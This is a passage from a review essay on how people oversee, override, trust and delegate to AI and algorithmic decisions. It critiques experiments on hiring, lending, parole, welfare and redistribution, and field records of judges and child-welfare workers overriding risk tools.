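Overseers can increase the total number of errors even if they catch many. Suppose an algorithm gets 10 cases in 100 wrong. An overseer who catches half of those errors but also reverses one in ten of the 90 correct decisions removes 5 errors and adds 9, so the total rises from 10 to 14. With an algorithm this accurate, she reduces errors only if she catches wrong decisions at more than nine times the rate at which she reverses correct ones. An overseer who applies a political preference to every case will struggle to do this, because most of the decisions she disagrees with will be correct under the rules.

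This result fits the idea that overseers respond to how unfair a decision seems to them. However, Dores-Cruz and colleagues could count it as an error when a participant followed her own view against the rules, whereas Paoli asked reviewers to follow their own views. An egalitarian who evens out every gap would look principled in Paoli's data, but would look like an unreliable caseworker in an agency whose rules tie support to something other than need.

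Incentives and clearer instructions reduced errors, which suggests that some of them came from inattention or confusion rather than politics. However, the abstract mentions no decisions attributed to a person, so these experiments can't show whether politics influences overseers differently when they check a human colleague's work.

### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals could tell when to follow an AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of about 4.30 euros, which tripled in value, and decided how much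 to return to the lender.

The researchers used these results to train models that predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5% for lending and from 91.3% to 84.5% for hiring. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

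Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues told those who saw grades which model had produced them, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The interface also showed how much weight the AI gave each characteristic.

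The warning did not change how much people relied on the AI. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed 55% of recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

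EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), the Commission's public account of the study, concludes that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This describes individual choices fairly but misses the effect on applicants as a group. Professionals favoured women without an AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The AI's grades affected choices even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics. Advice that changes only a few decisions can therefore change which group is favoured, if it always shifts decisions in the same direction.

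German professionals preferred German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italian ones, and the fair AI did not reduce this bias. Professionals who said they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, by about the same margin with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that people used the fair AI as a neutral baseline and then discriminated more precisely, which they had worried might happen.

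Their paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion. The design can't establish this, because nobody received the same advice from a human expert, and the professionals might have followed a human 55% of the time too. People often give too little weight to anyone's advice, and in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, overconfidence explained almost all of participants' underweighting of AI advice.

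The professionals' pay also makes the result harder to interpret. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers kept what their borrower returned. The generic models were more accurate in the researchers' data, so a professional who cared only about pay had some reason to follow a model she knew to be discriminatory. Spectators and reviewers in redistribution experiments have no such reason. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override, which the AI Act does not provide.

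### Warnings about bias in parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed warning. The researchers asked 48 Americans with no legal training to grant or deny parole to people from a US dataset of criminal histories. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart of how biased the AI supposedly was against an ethnic group. The order of the three conditions varied. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and white candidates and to men and women, so participants had no factual reason to treat the groups differently.

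Daish and colleagues used a simulated AI whose recommendations were right exactly half the time, and generated the bias charts from random numbers. Someone who ignored the AI would agree with it 50% of the time on average, but participants agreed 58.9% of the time. That is equivalent to following a worthless recommendation in about 18% of cases and ignoring it in the rest. With the chart, agreement was 56.6%, which is not a statistically significant drop.

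Daish and colleagues' main finding was that the charts made decisions fairer. They calculated the absolute difference in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. The average difference fell sharply across the three conditions, while accuracy stayed at about 60%.

This measure has a serious problem because even an unbiased person will do better on one group by luck, and luck matters more when she makes fewer decisions. The last row of the table shows the average difference that chance alone would produce for someone who treats everyone alike and is right 60% of the time.

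| Average accuracy difference, in percentage points | 8 decisions, no AI | 16 decisions, AI | 32 decisions, AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance could account for the entire decline. Averaging over 48 people doesn't remove the effect of chance, because absolute differences can't cancel out. Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions in a simulation they ran beforehand, but their results look almost exactly like what unequal numbers would produce. The charts may still have helped, but testing this would require the same number of decisions in each condition.

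Their other positive result has a similar weakness. The average share of parole denials that went to people who reoffended rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so a group with 60% accuracy must have been right in more than half of its denials overall. The average without AI was probably as low as 45% because some participants denied parole to very few people, which is more likely with 8 decisions than with 32.

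Many participants also misread the chart. Overall, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time. As in the hiring and lending study, nobody received recommendations attributed to a person, so the experiment can't show whether people treat an AI's recommendation differently from a person's.

### Correct answers and fair divisions

These experiments differ from Paoli's in more than their setting. In nearly all of them, the researchers could say whether a decision was right.

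| Experiment | Same output under a human label? | What makes a decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Yes | The list of correct answers |
| Dores-Cruz and colleagues | None mentioned | The standard for counting errors in the welfare cases |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No | How the applicant actually performed |
| Daish and colleagues | No | Whether the person reoffended |
| Paoli, both studies | Yes | Nothing beyond the reviewer's own fairness view |

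Whether a task has a correct answer might explain why the label mattered to teachers and not to Paoli's reviewers. Suppose a teacher isn't sure how to mark an essay. She may think an AI is more likely than a colleague to have marked it correctly, so the label changes how much error she expects if she leaves the mark alone. If she thinks a colleague's mark has a 60% chance of being 3 points too low and an AI's mark has a 40% chance, she expects an average error of 1.8 points from the colleague and 1.2 from the AI. She will therefore correct the AI less, even if she has no feelings about AI itself.

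By contrast, a reviewer who knows where a 4–0 gap came from has to decide whether the worker with nothing should have something, and an AI can't know her fairness view better than she does. The label gives her no new information about this, so she has less reason to respond to it. The hypothesis fits Paoli's first study less well, because reviewers there didn't know whether the gap came from Merit or Luck. That is a question of fact, and a reviewer might think an AI more or less reliable than a person in responding to it.

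This is only a hypothesis, and some of the teachers' results fit it badly. The teachers could work out the fair mark from the list, so they had little need to rely on an AI's competence. The lenient version had an equally clear answer, but the researchers found no significant deference there. Humanities teachers showed the largest effect, although marking in their subjects usually leaves more room for judgement than marking in science. The humanities result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every exercise came with a list of correct answers.

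A direct test of the hypothesis would compare decisions that differ only in whether they have a correct answer. Two workers complete a task, and one of them ends up with an extra 4 dollars. In one condition, a human or an AI reads the workers' answers and judges who performed better, and that worker gets the extra money. The reviewer also sees the answers and can pay 30 cents to change the division. In the other condition, everyone knows who performed better, and the human or AI decides only whether to reward performance. The divisions, stakes and fee are the same in both conditions. If the hypothesis is right, reviewers should override the AI less often than the human when the task is to judge performance, and equally often when it is to choose a fair division.

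Such an experiment would need more people than Paoli's studies because it compares one difference with another. It would need about 1,040 people to detect a 10-point change in the label's effect if reviewers overrode about a third of decisions, each reviewer saw four cases with the same label, and answers were correlated as in Paoli's first study. Antoniou's comparison of objective and subjective economic questions comes close to this design, but her participants evaluate answers rather than correct a division of other people's money.

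Paoli's second study can test a different part of the grading result, the idea that severity makes an AI look competent. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, reviewers know whether each earnings gap came from luck or performance. A 4–0 split of lucky earnings is harsh on the worker who gets nothing, while a 2–2 split of earned money is generous to the worker who performed worse. Meritocrats should consider both unfair. If they correct the harsh split less when it comes from an AI, but treat the generous one the same whether or not it does, the pattern that Goulas and colleagues report would extend to a task without a correct answer. The comparison is imperfect because the sum is fixed, so a split that is harsh on one worker is generous to the other, whereas a low mark harms a student without raising anyone else's mark.

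### Advice about dividing one's own money

Another registered experiment, *Decision making following advice from humans and AI*, compares human and AI influence on a task without a correct answer. DePaemelere, Mollerstrom and Thunstrom (2026) planned to have 1,200 people play a dictator game, in which each person divides 10 dollars between themselves and a recipient who has no say. Before choosing, each participant would get advice from a human, advice from an AI or no advice. The advice would be either to split the money evenly or to keep 8 dollars and give away 2.

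A separate group of 950 people would rate how socially appropriate each possible division is, with or without such advice. This resembles Niszczota and Antoniou's work on norms, except that a person makes the decision and the AI only advises. Another 120 people would predict the most common choice among people an AI had advised to be selfish. There is no matching group for selfish human advice, so the predictions can't show whether people expect an AI to be more persuasive than a human.

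Unlike the parole and hiring experiments, this design includes a comparison in which the advice is labelled as coming from a human. It also varies whether the advice is selfish or fair, as Goulas and colleagues varied the direction of the error. If people follow selfish advice more readily from an AI than from a human, but respond equally to fair advice from either, the effect of the label will again depend on the advice.

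The game is less closely linked to oversight because participants have a stake in the outcome. A participant may ignore the fair advice because she wants the money for herself, or follow the selfish advice because it gives her an excuse. An AI could be a better or worse excuse than a person, but this wouldn't matter to a reviewer who gains nothing either way. Nobody in the game earned the 10 dollars, so a meritocrat also has no performance to reward.

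With 240 people in each of the five groups, the study should reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the amounts people keep after human and AI advice. Showing that this difference depends on whether the advice was fair or selfish would require a larger effect, about 0.36 standard deviations. DePaemelere and colleagues planned to finish on 13 November 2026, and no results were public by December.

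## Whom people want as decision-maker and how they rate the result

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) asked people whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute their earnings, and 63.25% of choices went to the algorithm. Yet participants were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions than with a person's. They chose a decision-maker before seeing any payouts, whereas players in the Democratic AI experiment voted on payouts without knowing which came from a machine.

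### Choosing who divides your earnings

Chugunova and Luhan recruited 362 people through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Most earned tokens in three tasks: a coin toss (luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) and a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). Each task paid tokens of a different colour, worth between 1 and 6 cents each. Participants learned the exchange rates only at the end, so they couldn't focus on the most valuable colour.

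The researchers then put participants in pairs, showed them what each had earned, and asked each to choose a decision-maker. If the two disagreed, a random draw settled whose choice counted. Each person did this six times with different partners.

The human decision-maker was another participant, who was paid a flat 10 euros and told to make a fair decision. The algorithm copied the answers of 506 people in Britain and Germany who had said how they would divide such earnings. If one worker had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, for example, it left the earnings unchanged about 76% of the time and split them evenly about 22% of the time. Participants heard only that it would choose a fair distribution based on a survey of several hundred people.

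The 63.25% figure comes from 468 choices by 78 people. The researchers' significance test treats these choices as independent, which they probably aren't. But even if every participant had chosen the same way all six times, the 95% interval would run from about 53% to 74%, still above 50%.

Chugunova and Luhan expected people to choose the algorithm as protection against bias. To test this, they asked everyone to pick a favourite from two paintings and, in some sessions, revealed the answers, so that a human decision-maker could favour people who shared her taste. In those sessions 63.89% of participants chose the algorithm, hardly different from the share in the other sessions, and whether they stood to gain or lose from favouritism made little difference to their choice. But taste in paintings is a weak basis for discrimination, and fear of bias may matter more when a decision-maker can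 see someone's race or nationality.

Participants who had earned more than their partner were more likely to choose a person over the algorithm, by roughly 8 percentage points for the effort task and 11 for the talent task. Winning the coin toss made no clear difference. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that high earners expected a person to appreciate what it took to earn the tokens. If high earners did expect this, they were mistaken, because the human decision-makers divided tokens of every colour more equally than the algorithm did.

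Fairness ideals explained participants' choice of decision-maker much less well. The researchers counted how many common fairness principles, such as equal division or reward for performance, would cost each participant tokens, but this number did not predict whom participants chose.

### Why the algorithm's decisions were less popular

After seeing each division, participants rated its fairness and their satisfaction with it on seven-point scales. Ratings fell most when a division was inconsistent and matched no recognisable principle, for example when the decision-maker evened out the tokens from effort but left those from luck alone. Such divisions scored 1.38 points lower on fairness and about 0.8 points lower on satisfaction. The algorithm produced them 12% of the time, compared with 5% for people, because it made a separate random draw for each colour of token.

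Participants who could choose their decision-maker often experienced both kinds. They rated a human's decision about a quarter of a point higher on both scales than a similar decision by the algorithm, though the difference in fairness ratings falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Among all participants, that difference was only 0.12 points and clearly insignificant, which is why Chugunova and Luhan also describe the decisions as equally fair.

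Their estimates don't support their conclusion that a consistent algorithm would have outperformed the human decision-makers. The quarter-point gap already accounts for inconsistency, so it would remain if both decision-makers were equally consistent. A perfectly consistent algorithm would gain only about 0.07 points over people who were inconsistent 5% of the time.

Participants were surprisingly tolerant of principles they didn't share. Their fairness ratings depended little on how far the actual division of tokens was from the one they said they would have made. This is a problem for the override rule, which measures unfairness by the reviewer's own fairness view. If a meritocratic reviewer is equally tolerant, she may leave a lucky 4–0 split alone because she recognises a libertarian principle behind it. She would then override less than the rule predicts, whoever made the decision.

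Losing tokens lowered participants' fairness ratings by 0.90 points, almost four times the effect of having an algorithm as the decision-maker. When participants learned what their tokens were worth, those who had earned more raised their earlier ratings of the decision.

### Human discretion and the wish to delegate

*People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms* (Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whom people choose. Participants preferred a person who could decide freely to an algorithm that rigidly applied fairness principles written by people. A second study suggested that they valued the freedom to depart from the principles more than having a human decide.

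Differences in how the algorithms were described may explain much of this conflict. An algorithm that rigidly applies a principle lacks discretion, but Chugunova and Luhan's participants heard about one that drew on the views of several hundred people, which sounds more like a poll than a fixed rule. The ratings also suggest that people can value discretion in advance but dislike its results, because a decision-maker who departs from a principle may look inconsistent.

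In more recent experiments, people were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another person. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a choice between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose a donation themselves or delegate the choice. Half could delegate to an AI and half to another participant, and those who delegated never learned the outcome.

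In the first study, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other participant. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the shares were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for the other participant. People delegated to the AI more often than to the other participant, but most people in every group kept the decision for themselves.

Hüholt and Szech argue that delegating to an AI makes it easier to shed responsibility, because people can persuade themselves that the machine is better qualified. Some participants in the second study faced only a hypothetical donation, and comparing them with the other participants gives the argument some support.

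| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Delegated to another person | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI's moral ability, if the delegate was an AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI's moral ability, if the delegate was a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5. People rated AI more favorably when they had a real decision they could hand to it, as we would expect if they were looking for an excuse. But the increase is small, and other explanations are possible. For example, people with a real donation to make may have thought harder about what an AI could do.

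The reasons people gave for delegating are also ambiguous. In the first study, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, compared with 1 of the 27 who delegated to a person. Only 13 of the 68 mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility, compared with 12 of the 27. Hüholt and Szech treat the claim that the AI would decide better as self-justification, but some people may have sincerely believed it.

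The table also shows that hypothetical questions can miss most of people's preference for an AI delegate. The gap between AI and human delegates was 5 percentage points when nothing was at stake and 14 when the donation was real.

Whether people appear to favour AI depends partly on the alternative. Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose between an algorithm and a stranger, and could not decide for themselves. Hüholt and Szech offered each participant either an AI or a stranger as a delegate, so participants compared that delegate with their own judgement. Many people may feel that if a human is going to decide, they should do it themselves, an objection that doesn't apply to an AI.

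People's preferences also depend on their role, but the pattern differs between studies. Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier study of a fictional layoff in which the people affected favoured a human decision-maker, unlike those affected in Hamburg. They also cite evidence that observers reward someone less for delegating to a machine than to a person. People may therefore be happy to hand their own difficult choices to an AI but disapprove when others do the same.

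An overseer can also avoid responsibility by leaving a decision alone. If an AI's decision is a better excuse than a colleague's, she will override the AI less often, even if she doesn't especially trust it. This kind of reluctance is *r* in the theory section.

### Beliefs about ability and dislike of algorithms

A choice of decision-maker can't separate beliefs about a machine's ability from a dislike of choosing it, the distinction that Antoniou set out to test. In her model, a person evaluates a piece of work by combining what she expects from its source with what she can see of its quality. Her extra willingness to approve the same work from a human is

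k × (μH − μA) + (cA − cH)

where μH and μA are the abilities she expects of humans and algorithms, cA and cH measure her dislike of approving work from each, and k is the weight she puts on her expectations. The clearer the evidence about the work itself, the smaller k becomes. The difference between cA and cH does not shrink, so it plays the same role as *d* in the override rule.

Suppose a person expects economists to score 70 out of 100 and chatbots 60, and her dislike of chatbots is worth 3 points. If the work is hard to judge and k, the weight she gives her expectations, is 0.5, the economist's advantage is 5 + 3, or 8 points. If the work is easy to judge and k is 0.1, the advantage falls to 1 + 3, or 4 points. Her dislike still adds 3 points when the work is easy to judge, so a bias that disappears as the evidence improves must have come from beliefs.

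To test this, Antoniou showed 349 people in Britain five answers to economic questions and paid them 50 pence for each one they correctly judged to be right or wrong. Some participants thought the answers came from economists, some thought they came from AI chatbots, and a smaller group was told nothing about the source. The questions were either objective, with an answer that could be calculated, or subjective, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing shortage. For the subjective questions, the right answer was the one that at least 70% of academic economists had agreed on.

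Antoniou subtracts the number of answers each participant rejected from the number they accepted. In percentage terms, participants accepted economists' answers to subjective questions 2.6 percentage points more often than chatbots' answers (95% interval −3.8 to 9.0). They accepted economists' answers to objective questions 1.2 points less often (95% interval −8.7 to 6.3). She concludes that there was no evidence of aversion to chatbots' answers.

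This is not strong evidence that there was no effect. Antoniou calculates that her test on subjective questions had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect. She also reports that the ratings of humans and chatbots were statistically equivalent, but her definition of equivalence allows a difference of up to 15 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point effect among the Greek teachers.

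Participants judged an average of 1.18 more answers correctly, out of five, when the questions were subjective. This is a more basic problem for the comparison between question types, which assumes that objective answers are easier to judge. The objective questions involved reasoning about taxes, interest and opportunity costs, which many people find difficult. If the evidence from them was harder to use, the experiment can't separate beliefs from dislike in the way the model requires.

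Naming a source affected acceptance more than which source was named. Participants accepted 34% of objective answers with no stated source, but about 45% of the same answers when Antoniou attributed them to either economists or chatbots. The group without a source had only 38 people, but the result suggests that both labels gave the answers some authority.

Antoniou's task also gives participants little reason to act on a dislike of AI, because approving a chatbot's correct answer earns them 50 pence and gives the chatbot no power over anyone. Someone who objects to machines dividing people's money could still mark a machine's arithmetic as right. She suggests that aversion may be more common when people have to entrust a decision to an algorithm.

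### Faster benefits and more wrongful refusals

Welfare claimants may have to choose between a slow human decision and a faster but less accurate one by an AI. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, surveyed 987 Americans and 1,462 Britons about this choice in 2022. In the American version, public servants took eight weeks to decide. The AI was one to six weeks faster, but its rate of wrongly rejected claims was 5 to 30 percentage points higher. People gave their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

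On average, getting a decision one week sooner made up for a loss in accuracy of 2.4 percentage points in the United States and 5 points in Britain. These trade-offs don't show that people preferred the AI. When it was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the average British answer was 45.4, slightly in favor of humans.

Benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid a small bonus for accurate guesses. British claimants predicted non-claimants' views almost perfectly.

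An agency that consults the general public could therefore choose a faster and harsher system than claimants want. An overseer who has never claimed benefits could misunderstand claimants in the same way when trying to decide as they would wish. However, all the choices were hypothetical, and Dong and colleagues collected them before ChatGPT was released, so attitudes may have changed.

Some British participants also learned that claimants could seek redress if they felt the system had wrongly rejected them. These participants believed they would be able to appeal, but this did not change how they traded speed for accuracy.

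### How little human review people require

Human involvement has a much stronger effect on how people rate courts. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, mainly because they expected AI judges to be less accurate and thorough. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, then tested whether adding a human would narrow this gap. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

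The human judge with a recommendation scored as well as the human judge deciding alone, even when she reviewed the recommendation only briefly. The researchers varied whether her review was thorough or brief, according to an earlier abstract of the work (Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics [ACLE], 2025).

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation. If people rate AI judges poorly because they doubt that AI is thorough, a hurried human check should not reassure them completely. They may assume that any human judge will notice a serious mistake, or they may care more about having a person in charge than about what that person does. Human review removed the whole gap among white and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals.

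Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. Green similarly objects that ineffective oversight makes a faulty system look safe. If people rate a cursory review as highly as a careful one, public opinion gives a court or benefits agency little incentive to improve its oversight.

The contrast with the British appeals result may come from timing. A judge reviews a recommendation before the decision takes effect, whereas a claimant has to notice an error and challenge it herself. The tasks also differed, since participants rated the fairness of a court's decision in one study and chose who should decide on a benefit in the other.

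*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) suggests, like Dolan's experiments, that people can judge humans and machines differently without acting on it. Participants could pay to punish real decision-makers who had acted selfishly after advice from an AI or a human. They punished selfish choices more harshly if the advice had been generous and more leniently if it had been selfish. They held decision-makers more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human, but did not punish them more.

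### From preferences to overrides

The studies differ from an override in what people respond to, whether they have money at stake and what their response costs.

| Study | What people respond to | Own money at stake? | Cost of responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chugunova and Luhan, choices | A type of decision-maker | Yes | None |
| Chugunova and Luhan, ratings | An actual division | Yes | None |
| Hüholt and Szech | A possible delegate | No | None |
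| Antoniou | A particular answer | Yes | A lost bonus if wrong |
| Dong and colleagues | A speed and an error rate | No, hypothetical | None |
| Chen and colleagues | A court decision and how it was made | No | None |
| Paoli | A particular division | Only the fee | The fee |

Irlenbusch makes a similar distinction between kinds of behaviour in his survey. He places delegation and overriding under accountability, where the risks include shifting blame, conforming too much and rejecting a system defensively. He places accepting or contesting an allocation under fairness, where one risk is that people mistake an algorithm for an objective judge. He argues that acceptance alone doesn't show whether people trust an AI appropriately, because the appropriate level of trust depends on how good the system is.

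These studies support conflicting predictions for Paoli's study, which had a null result. The choices in Hamburg and the readiness to delegate to AI suggest that people will override an algorithm less than a person, but the lower ratings of the algorithm's decisions suggest that they will override it more.

In Paoli's second study, reviewers see both the division and the source of the gap, so they don't have to rely on the general expectations behind a preference for one kind of decision-maker. Ratings are closer to overrides than those preferences are, because people give them after seeing the outcome, but we can't convert a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale into the number of cents someone would pay.

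The ratings are more useful for comparing the strength of different influences. In Hamburg, an incoherent division lowered the fairness rating more than five times as much as an algorithmic decision-maker did. In the punishment experiment, the advice had an effect regardless of its source. Both results fit Paoli's report that reviewers responded to the unfairness they expected rather than to the label.

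People with their own money at stake may respond differently from a reviewer. They rate a division as fairer when they get more than their partner, which a reviewer has no reason to do. The responses of the Hamburg participants and the benefit claimants are therefore more useful for predicting who will appeal against an AI's decision than for predicting how often a caseworker will override one.

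## Records of overrides in courts, child welfare and recruitment

A judge or recruiter who departs from a system's recommendation pays no fee, but someone else may stay in jail or miss out on a job as a result. Courts, a child-protection hotline and a job platform have records of many thousands of such choices. What researchers call an override in these settings is closer to rejecting advice, because the system recommends and a person decides.

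### A lenient default in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides by phone whether the person must post money to leave jail. A court officer adds up points from yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. The officer can then tell the judge whether the total means a low, moderate or high risk that the person will miss court or be rearrested. This checklist is much simpler than the AI systems in the experiments. In 2011, Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to consider such a tool (The Intercept, 2020).

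The same law also recommended that judges not ask for money from anyone at low or moderate risk, which covered 90% of cases. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, and compared the change in cases that received the recommendation with the change in high-risk cases, which didn't. Bail without money became 15 percentage points more common, up from 31%.

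Judges still rejected the recommendation more than half the time. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge followed it for only 37% of eligible defendants. The share of these defendants who got out before trial, with or without paying, rose from 63% to 67%, but would have reached 100% if judges had always complied.

Most judges already knew the risk level before the law, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. But some had not been using the risk levels, and the law may have changed their decisions by making them check. To separate the two effects, Albright compared people just below the cut-off for high risk, who qualified for the recommendation, with people just above it. Those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely after it. Allowing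 for judges who had ignored the risk levels, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points to the recommendation itself, a 30–40% increase relative to the 16% of people just above the cut-off who avoided money bail.

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but they can't tell whether someone in jail would have behaved well outside. A judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it. The term *r* in the override rule represents this reluctance to go against a decision.

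The legislature wrote this recommendation, however, and some judges may have been obeying a new law. Albright also cites a study in which sentencing guideline recommendations still affected sentences when human calculation errors had made them too high or too low. People evidently give weight to recommendations that don't come from an algorithm, so the Kentucky effect may have little to do with the algorithm.

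### How the racial gap grew

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, cite another result from Albright's research on Kentucky, that judges overrode the tool more often for Black defendants than for otherwise similar white ones. The tool's recommendation raised the rate of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, a gap of 3.3 points would have remained because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. The 2025 version of Albright's paper leaves this comparison out of its main text.

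Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges favouring white defendants. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less.

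In an invented example, one judge follows a recommendation of leniency for 60% of defendants and another for 40%, and neither considers race. Each judge sees 1,000 defendants, including 50 Black defendants in the first court and 300 in the second. Across both courts, 43% of Black defendants and 52% of white defendants get the lenient outcome.

Judges in places with more Black residents may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from political criticism. But those places also tended to be less rural, and the link between a judge's caseload and her response was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how rural a place was.

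Ge and colleagues work out when selective compliance can make a fair algorithm harmful. Suppose judges on their own would release 50% of one group and 60% of another, and the algorithm recommends releasing 70% of both. If the judges follow it only for the second group, the gap in release rates grows from 10 points to 20. If the algorithm instead recommends 55% for both groups, no pattern of compliance can widen the gap.

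In general, a recommendation is safe in this sense only if it is at least as favorable to the worse-off group as judges' existing decisions, no more favorable to the better-off group, and has no larger gap between the groups than those decisions do. The first two conditions must hold for every type of case. If judges already treat the groups equally, the only safe recommendation is to keep deciding the same way. Before the law, Black and white defendants in Kentucky who would have qualified for the recommendation got similar bail decisions, so almost any recommendation that changed what judges did could have opened a gap.

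### Whether judges improve on the algorithm

Judges might reject algorithmic recommendations for good reasons. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether they do in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted risk assessment early. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

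A judge may be good at predicting who will reoffend and still override the algorithm because she wants fewer people in jail. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

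She detained some of those 80, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less at random, and other judges released similar people. Angelova and colleagues used those judges' records to estimate the missing outcomes.

On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than random overrides would have. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court can't tell which judges override well by counting their overrides.

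Angelova and colleagues measure success by misconduct because the law lets judges in the city consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who released a high-risk defendant because jail seemed unfair to a first-time offender would count as a poor predictor. The results were similar across defendants of different races, ages and charges, which makes it less likely that such motives explain them. But the results don't show whether an override was fair by the judge's own standard, which we need to know for the override rule.

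### Calls about children

Green mentions one exception, a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where overseers did better. Workers there use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

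The fault is useful to researchers because it created errors that had nothing to do with the workers. Those errors may also have been easier to catch, since a worker who has just heard about a child's situation can notice a score that doesn't fit the call. Bail judges had the harder task of spotting ordinary mispredictions by a tool that was working as intended.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of hotline decisions and interviewed workers. The gap between the shares of Black and white children sent for investigation was 9% after the workers' decisions, and would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they knew the algorithm missed.

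Human discretion thus roughly halved the racial gap in Allegheny and almost tripled it in Kentucky, compared with what would have happened if everyone had followed the tool. These comparisons don't show what the gaps would have been if the workers had never had a score, and a smaller gap is fairer only if the calls about Black and white children were otherwise similar.

Child protection isn't redistribution, since investigating one family doesn't directly take anything from another. No benefits agency seems to have published comparable records of how often caseworkers change an AI's decision about money.

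### Recruiters and a list of candidates

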